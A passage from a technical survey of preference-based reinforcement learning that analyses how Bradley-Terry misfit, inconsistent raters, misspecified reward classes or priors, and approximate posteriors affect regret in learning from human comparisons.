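Suppose half the answers come from a logistic rater and half from a rater who tosses a coin. The combined link still increases with the utility difference, but it never rises above 75%, so it is not logistic. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives B 0.57 and C 1.40. The gamble then appears to be worth only 0.42, so the learner prefers B, even though the logistic rater's answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can estimate each rater's decisiveness separately. Otherwise it can include a rate of random answers in the link.

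Raters may also value different things. If a randomly chosen rater answers each comparison and all raters follow the same linear link, the answers have the same probabilities as those of a single rater with the group's average utilities. Curved links break this equivalence and can even produce cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) restates the known result that three people are enough to produce a cycle. If their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce these majorities, and a Bradley-Terry fit assigns all three options the same reward.

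In this case both the theorems and the usual definition of regret fail, because regret measures lost utility and the group has no common utility. One response is to look for a policy that does as well as possible in comparisons against any rival, which game theory can define without a reward. Zhang and Ying point out that this changes the goal, since the most preferred policy can differ from the one with the highest expected utility, as with B and the gamble.

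A milder condition is that one option beats every other in a majority of comparisons, even if the rest form cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds this pattern in human votes on a selection of language models, where GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time but the win rates did not fit a complete ordering. These are raw win rates, so sampling noise may account for some of the violations of that ordering.

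### A budget for imperfect answers

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, from March 2026, bounds regret without assuming that the raters' errors take a particular form. In each episode, M raters compare a run of the learner's policy with a run of a fixed reference policy. An ideal rater would prefer the learner's run with some probability, and each actual rater's probability may differ from it. For each rater, the absolute differences over K episodes must sum to at most a budget ω, whichever policies the learner runs.

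The paper gives the following bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors except where shown. In the linear cases, d_T and d_P are the numbers of features for trajectories and dynamics. In the general case, d_T and d_P are eluder dimensions, and N_T and N_P are covering numbers, which play the same role as the bracketing numbers for PbTS.

| Setting | Regret |
|---|---|
| Any algorithm, in its worst case | At least max(√(K/M), ω), up to a ceiling of K |
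| Linear model, known dynamics | At most d_T√(K/M) + d_T·ω |
| Linear model, unknown dynamics | At most d_T√(K/M) + (d_T + H·d_P)ω + H√(d_P³K) |
| General classes, unknown dynamics | At most √(d_T·K·log(N_T/δ)/M) + (d_T + d_P)ω + √(d_P·H·K·log(N_P/δ)) + HKε |
| Optimistic learner that ignores the deviations, in its worst case | At least min(ω√K, K) |

The upper bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In the general case, ε is the accuracy of a step that thins out old data, and the last term grows linearly in K unless ε shrinks as K increases.

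To see why no learner can avoid the ω term, suppose two options have probabilities of beating the reference policy that differ by δ (not the δ in the table). The raters can hide the difference by answering as if the options were equally good. This uses δ of the budget each time the learner tries the better option, so they can do it for at least ω/δ episodes. During those episodes, the answers have the same distribution whichever option is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, the learner loses δ/2 per episode, or ω/2 in total. Posterior sampling does no better, even with a prior that gives each possibility its correct weight, because the answers never change the posterior.

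A fixed error in every comparison makes ω proportional to K. For example, when a logistic rater compares B with the gamble, her answers differ from a linear link spanning −8 to 8 by 0.22 on average. A learner that assumes this linear link therefore needs a budget of at least 0.22K. A rater with a lasting misconception, as in the model behind PSPL, also makes ω proportional to K. When ω is proportional to K, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for every set of raters within the budget.

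When deviations are rare, the paper's algorithm limits their effect by giving less weight to comparisons it was uncertain about. With a million episodes, one rater and ω = 32, the lower bound for the optimistic learner that ignores deviations is about 32,000. The weighted algorithm's bound is about 1,000 if the dynamics are known and d_T is set to 1. The lower bound applies to optimistic least squares, so it does not show that DPS performs as badly, although the regression in DPS is also unweighted.

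Additional raters reduce only part of the regret. A hundred raters would cut √(K/M) from 1,000 to 100, but they all watch the same two runs, so the learner gets no extra information about the dynamics. The regret from learning the dynamics therefore remains at least of order √K. The designer must also supply an upper limit on ω. If that limit is too low, the only guarantee left is that regret is at most K.

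These bounds measure regret by the probability of beating the reference policy rather than by expected utility. If the reference policy always produces A, the logistic rater prefers B to A 88% of the time and the gamble to A 65% of the time, so B counts as optimal. A learner that always chooses B then satisfies the theorem with no regret, but loses 0.4 in expected utility every episode. If the reference policy always produces C, the gamble beats C 15% of the time and B beats it only 0.2% of the time, so the gamble counts as optimal.

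### How well the Bradley-Terry model fits human answers

Checking a link function directly requires many comparisons of the same pair, but datasets for training reward models usually compare each pair of responses only once, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes. The largest tests therefore use Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Each model has one score, and the scores imply how often any model should beat any other.

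Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested these implied odds on 1.8 million votes about 129 models. Before looking at any votes, they sorted pairs of models by how closely related the two were. They then estimated a multiplier for how much more lopsided the votes between related models were than the scores predicted, with unrelated pairs as the baseline. A multiplier of 1 would mean that related pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model as well as unrelated pairs do.

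| Pair of models | 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Same votes, counting all ties | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

For example, results against other models imply that Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of 7,797. The 2025 sample was much smaller and gave weaker evidence for each kind of pair, but the three multipliers together still differed significantly from 1. The likely explanation is that voters focus on the few details that differ when two answers are nearly alike.

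On votes held out from the fit, plain Bradley-Terry scores made the log-odds between related models about 9% too small. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gets the order nearly right but some of the gaps wrong, and errors in the gaps matter when outcomes are random. If A and B were near-copies with a multiplier of 1.37, and the learner compared A with B and A with C, it would estimate B at 2.74 and C at 8, and would again prefer B to the gamble.

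This could affect posterior sampling more as it learns, because its two policies become more alike. Bakshi and colleagues raise a similar possibility for reward models trained on pairs of answers from a single language model, but their evidence is mixed. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, such pairs had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. Arena scores also average over many prompts and voters, so disagreement between voters could produce the same pattern even if each voter followed the Bradley-Terry model.

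Xing ran a different test on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must sum to zero. In these votes, the sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Both studies reject an exact fit, but they disagree about the cause. Limited attention should make votes less decisive when models are hard to tell apart, whereas Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were more decisive.

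A small misfit can also affect rankings. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that with n options, a deviation from the model of order 1/√n can make one standard fitting method rank two options in the opposite order to their overall win rates. This is also roughly the smallest deviation that a statistical test can reliably detect.

Individuals are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had originally called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This fits the assumption that larger gaps between options produce more reliable choices, although ten people are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

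Evidence about trajectories suggests that the learner can also feed the wrong quantity into the link. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, and in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. A model in which people judge how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour fitted human answers better than one based on total reward. The two models agree for complete episodes with the same start and deterministic outcomes, because nothing remains to happen after the end, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Someone who judges decisions rather than luck may prefer the gamble to B even when it produced A, and a learner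 that assumes she is judging utility would conclude that she likes A.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch with training and interfaces designed to make people's answers follow the model the learner assumes, instead of changing that model.

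## A true reward outside the model or the prior

If the learner correctly models how the person chooses but cannot represent what she values, its regret can be as large as possible, and her answers may show no sign of a problem.

### A trajectory the learner never tries

In one example, the task has one state, two actions a and b, and H = 2. The person wants variety, so she gives utility 1 to ab and ba and 0 to aa and bb. Her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

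DPS assumes that utility is a sum of two rewards, r_a and r_b, so aa has value 2r_a, bb has value 2r_b, and both ab and ba have value r_a + r_b. The value of a mixed trajectory is the average of the other two values, so it can only be best if r_a and r_b are equal. A Gaussian draw makes them equal with probability zero, so either aa or bb is strictly best and DPS never runs ab or ba. Both policies lose 1 in every episode, and regret after K episodes is 2K, the largest possible value.

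When the two draws disagree, the person compares aa with bb and picks each half the time. The additive model is wrong, but with r_a = r_b it predicts exactly these frequencies. As answers accumulate, the learner therefore becomes more certain that the two rewards are equal and that all four trajectories are equally good.

Adding offline comparisons that include the good trajectory does not help either. Suppose a designer adds a thousand comparisons of ab with aa and a thousand of ab with bb, and the person prefers ab about 73% of the time in both sets. Under an additive model, ab's wins over aa are evidence that b is worth more than a, and its wins over bb are evidence of the opposite, so the two sets roughly cancel. If the designer added only the comparisons with aa, the model would fit them well with r_b − r_a = 1. The learner would then choose bb and predict that bb beats aa 88% of the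 time.

A wrong reward class can also be harmless. If rewards could differ between steps, the learner could reward a at the first step and b at the second. This reward wrongly ranks ba last, but its best trajectory, ab, is optimal under the true reward. Comparing ab with aa or bb would support this reward, so the learner would tend to settle on ab or, by symmetry, on ba.

### Adding features of whole trajectories

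Novoseller and colleagues point out that many methods treat utility as linear in some features of a trajectory, and visit counts are only one choice of features. For the person who wants variety, the designer can add a feature that equals 1 when a trajectory uses both actions. The feature vectors are (2, 0, 0) for aa, (0, 2, 0) for bb and (1, 1, 1) for ab and ba. The class now includes the true weights, (0, 0, 1).

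A mixed trajectory is best whenever m, the weight on the new feature, exceeds the absolute difference between r_a and r_b. With independent standard Gaussian priors, this happens in about 20% of draws, so at least one of the two policies in the first episode mixes the actions 35% of the time. With a linear link, the information-ratio argument for DPS with known dynamics still applies, because expected labels are linear in the feature differences. The information ratio is at most half the number of features, or 3/2.

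Planning becomes harder because the state must now record the learner's first action. If the person may care about any two state-action pairs occurring together, the planner may have to track every state-action pair visited so far.

| Environment | State-action pairs | Extra features, one for each two pairs | Possible sets of visited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| Mountain Car | 300 | 44,850 | About 2 × 10^90 |

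This is manageable in RiverSwim but not in Mountain Car, where only a small fraction of these sets can occur in one episode, but that is still far too many. The designer also has to think of the right feature, and in the variety task the data that DPS collects contain no sign that a feature is missing.

### Where the posterior goes instead

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when every candidate is wrong. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's probability. Berk proved such a result in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart later extended the theory to infinite-dimensional models. If a person prefers ab to aa 73% of the time and a candidate predicts 50%, the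 divergence is 0.11. With each answer, the candidate then typically loses about a tenth of its weight relative to a correct one.

Which candidate is closest depends on the comparisons in the data, which an online learner chooses itself. The posterior-sampling identity also fails, because the true reward no longer has the same distribution as a posterior draw. For approximate Thompson sampling, *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) bounds the loss by the sum of two errors: how far the drawn model undervalues the best option, and how far it overvalues the option it picks. With a correct prior and exact posterior draws, a proof only has to control the error at the chosen option; otherwise it has to control both. In the variety task, if utilities are measured relative to aa, the error at the chosen option shrinks to zero while the error about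 ab stays at 1.

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyze Thompson sampling with two actions and two candidate models when neither model is true. If different actions are optimal under the two models, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data from each action. One application is a seller who misjudges how strongly buyers react to price.

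For example, suppose a seller assumes that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by one, and considers two demand curves, 12 − price and 8 − price. The best price is 6 under the high curve and 4 under the low curve. Actual sales vary around the true curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the seller initially gives the two candidate curves equal probability.

| True demand | Average sales at price 6 (predicted: 6 or 2) | Average sales at price 4 (predicted: 8 or 4) | Long-run behaviour | Average revenue lost per period |
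|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5 × price | 4.5 | 5.5 | Settles on either price, with probability 1/2 each | 0 or 5 |
| 12.5 − 1.5 × price | 3.5 | 6.5 | Keeps switching, with each price half the time | 2.5 |

In the top row, each price produces sales closer to the prediction of the curve used to choose it, so a seller who comes to favor one price tends to keep favoring it. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. In the bottom row, each price produces evidence for the other curve, so the seller never settles on one price. In both cases the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

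If one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, the posterior converges to that model, which is harmless only if the model recommends the better action. If both models recommend the worse action, the learner takes it forever. The variety task resembles this second case, because the learner rejects the mixed trajectories under every draw. Dai and colleagues also extend the analysis to longer finite lists of models, where they expect endless switching among all the models to be rarer. Their learner observes numerical outcomes rather than preferences.

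An optimistic algorithm can also face a constant loss per round. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies bandits whose objective penalises departures from a reference policy. If some candidate reward is within ζ of the truth everywhere, the algorithm's regret bound gains a term of order Tζ² over T rounds. With ζ = 0.1 and constants set to 1, this term allows a loss of 0.01 in every round. In the variety task, every additive utility is off by at least 1/2 on at least one of the four trajectories.

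### Priors that give the truth too little weight

Even if the reward class contains the true reward, the prior may give the true environment too little probability for a useful guarantee. If that probability is p > 0, regret in the true environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p, because Bayesian regret is an average weighted by the prior and regret is never negative. For p = 0.001, this bound is 1,000 times the Bayesian one. If Bayesian regret grows like √K, guaranteeing the same average regret per episode then takes a million times as many episodes. For p = 0, there is no guarantee. Goo and Hong's bound allows any prior, but it also has to be divided by p to bound regret in the true environment.

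With a Gaussian prior, every reward vector has probability zero, so dividing by p is useless even if the prior is sensible. The weight the prior puts near the true vector matters instead. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu, 2024) cites a result by O'Donoghue that compares whole distributions of environments. By that result, Bayesian regret stays sublinear under a wrong prior as long as every set of environments with probability zero under that prior also has probability zero under the true distribution.

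A low p usually multiplies regret by less than 1/p. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied bandits with two actions and two candidate models. They showed that if the models' likelihoods are never too far apart, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p), and they constructed problems that reach this order for small p. With p = 0.001, the factor is about 32 instead of 1,000. For p close to 1, the corresponding rate is √((1 − p)T).

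Their proof relies on a fact about Bayes' rule. If the truth is among the candidates, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior probability never changes. In the delivery example, suppose the true chance of reaching the clear path is 0.9 and the robot gives this value probability 1/2, with the rest on 0.3. The inverse is 2. After one short run, the probability is 3/4 if the robot reaches the clear path and 1/8 if it lands in mud, so the average inverse is

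0.9 · 4/3 + 0.1 · 8 = 2.

The true candidate's probability therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one-twentieth of its starting value. The argument also works for a person's answers, because it only needs the probabilities each candidate assigns to the possible answers to add up to 1. It doesn't apply when the truth is outside the prior.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds the reward that Thompson sampling loses over a short period when its prior is slightly wrong. The error ε is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the right one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the rewards of different actions differ by at most B, Thompson sampling over T decisions loses at most 2T²εB compared with using the right prior.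 This is because the wrong prior changes the distribution of the learner's history by at most 2Tε, and a changed history lowers the total reward by at most BT.

With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the loss is at most 20 over 100 decisions, but the bound is uninformative from 500 decisions onwards. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the dependence on T² is unavoidable for some priors when T is well below 1/ε. The proof of the upper bound does not depend on bandit structure. For a preference learner that draws two worlds per episode from its exact posterior, the same argument would limit the loss to 8HK²ε, since the two trajectories together have a utility between 0 and 2H.

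Their simulations also show that correlations in the prior matter. In a six-armed bandit with correlated rewards and ten decisions per task, an agent that learned only the prior's mean from earlier tasks performed well below one given the correct prior. An agent that also learned the correlations eventually performed almost as well as the one given the correct prior. The ridge prior in DPS ignores such correlations.

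Over long periods in a fixed environment, a low prior weight may matter little. Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a learner that knows the rewards but not the dynamics. If the prior puts enough weight near the truth, with high probability the number of suboptimal actions is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log T. With a finite list of candidates, any positive weight on the truth is enough, and the weight affects only the constant. This is compatible with Liu and Li's √(T/p) lower bound, because they choose a harder problem, with a smaller gap between the actions, as T grows.

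When the prior excludes the truth, the robot can still learn the right policy if the prior includes a value close enough to it. Suppose the robot knows the rewards but thinks the chance of reaching the clear path is either 0.3 or 0.5, when it is really 0.9. The long route is better under both values, so the robot never tries the short one and loses 0.3 on every run. If the designer adds 0.7 to the list, even with a tiny weight, the robot will eventually draw it and take the short route. The results of those runs shift weight towards 0.7, so the robot settles on the right policy even though its model is still wrong.

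Gopalan and Mannor's experiment seems to have used a prior that excluded the true parameters. They simulated a queue whose arrival rate depends on two parameters, with true scaled values of 0.6 and 0.3. The printed grid for the second parameter runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, so it omits 0.3. Thompson sampling still had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 over long runs.

Liu and Li, Simchowitz and colleagues, and Gopalan and Mannor do not study trajectory preferences, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference learners. The exception is the division by p, which applies to any kind of data.

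### Posteriors that are only approximate

Even with the right class and prior, most learners can only approximate the posterior. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that a small approximation error that never shrinks can cause linear regret in a bandit. KL divergence is not symmetric, and an approximation with a small divergence in one direction can still be seriously wrong.

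One such mistake is exploring too much. If the divergence from the posterior to the approximation can be 0.01, the approximation can pick the worse of two arms about 1% of the time forever, even when the posterior is almost certain. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms, this adds about 1,000 to the regret over a million rounds and 10,000 over ten million.

The opposite mistake is to give an option zero probability. Suppose the posterior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better, but arm 1 is in fact better. If the approximation drops the 10% chance that arm 1 is better, the learner always plays arm 2, even though the approximation's divergence to the posterior is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. If arm 2's rewards carry no information about the gap between the arms, the posterior stays at 90%, and the learner loses the full gap in every round.

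The problem is worse in a duel because when an approximation drops arm 1, both draws pick arm 2, and comparing arm 2 with itself provides no information. The failure can therefore occur without the special prior that Phan and colleagues assume.

Draws that are merely too narrow also slow learning. In the earlier task with one state and two actions, two draws disagreed 11% of the time after ten answers for action 2. PSPL's bootstrap gives draws with roughly a third of the correct variance when it keeps each comparison with probability 0.75. With a third of the correct variance, two draws would disagree only 0.65% of the time, and the learner would get an informative comparison about once in 150 episodes instead of once in nine.

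Phan and colleagues fix approximations that explore too little by sometimes picking an arm at random. The probability of a random pick must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the learner keeps trying every arm. A probability of 1/t in round t meets both conditions. In their simulations with 50 arms, random picks reduced the regret of two common approximations, including ensemble sampling, which picks at random from a fixed number of models. Random picks cannot fix an approximation that explores too much. They would not help in the variety task either, because the additive model cannot use the information in the random trajectories.

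*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) shows that, in a framework based on Bayesian upper confidence bounds, sublinear regret is possible if the divergence is limited in both directions. One limit rules out an approximation that keeps picking the worse arm 1% of the time, because its divergence to the posterior keeps growing as the posterior becomes certain. The other limit rules out an approximation that drops the better arm, because the divergence in the other direction is then infinite.

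A small prediction error is not enough by itself. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, proves that approximations close enough to the exact posterior keep its fast regret rates, up to an added error term. But in that setting, regret measures the quality of predictions, and the learner does not choose which data it sees.

Langevin sampling is a more promising way to approximate the draws. It repeatedly moves a candidate towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise, and after enough steps the candidate is approximately a posterior draw. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) combines each new proposal with the current estimate and uses this to prove a regret guarantee.

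For reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, Jorge and colleagues prove that a Langevin version of PSRL has Bayesian regret of order H√(dK) for d unknown parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The posterior must satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which roughly means the sampler does not get stuck in one region for too long. A constant α measures how strongly the inequality holds, and the bound requires α to grow in proportion to the amount of data.

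The Bradley-Terry model meets part of this condition. With linear rewards and a Gaussian prior, the reward posterior has a single peak and satisfies the inequality for any number of answers. But α depends on the least certain direction, and the overall level of reward stays as uncertain as under the prior, so α cannot grow as required. The designer could remove this direction, but α would still stop growing whenever the two policies coincide.
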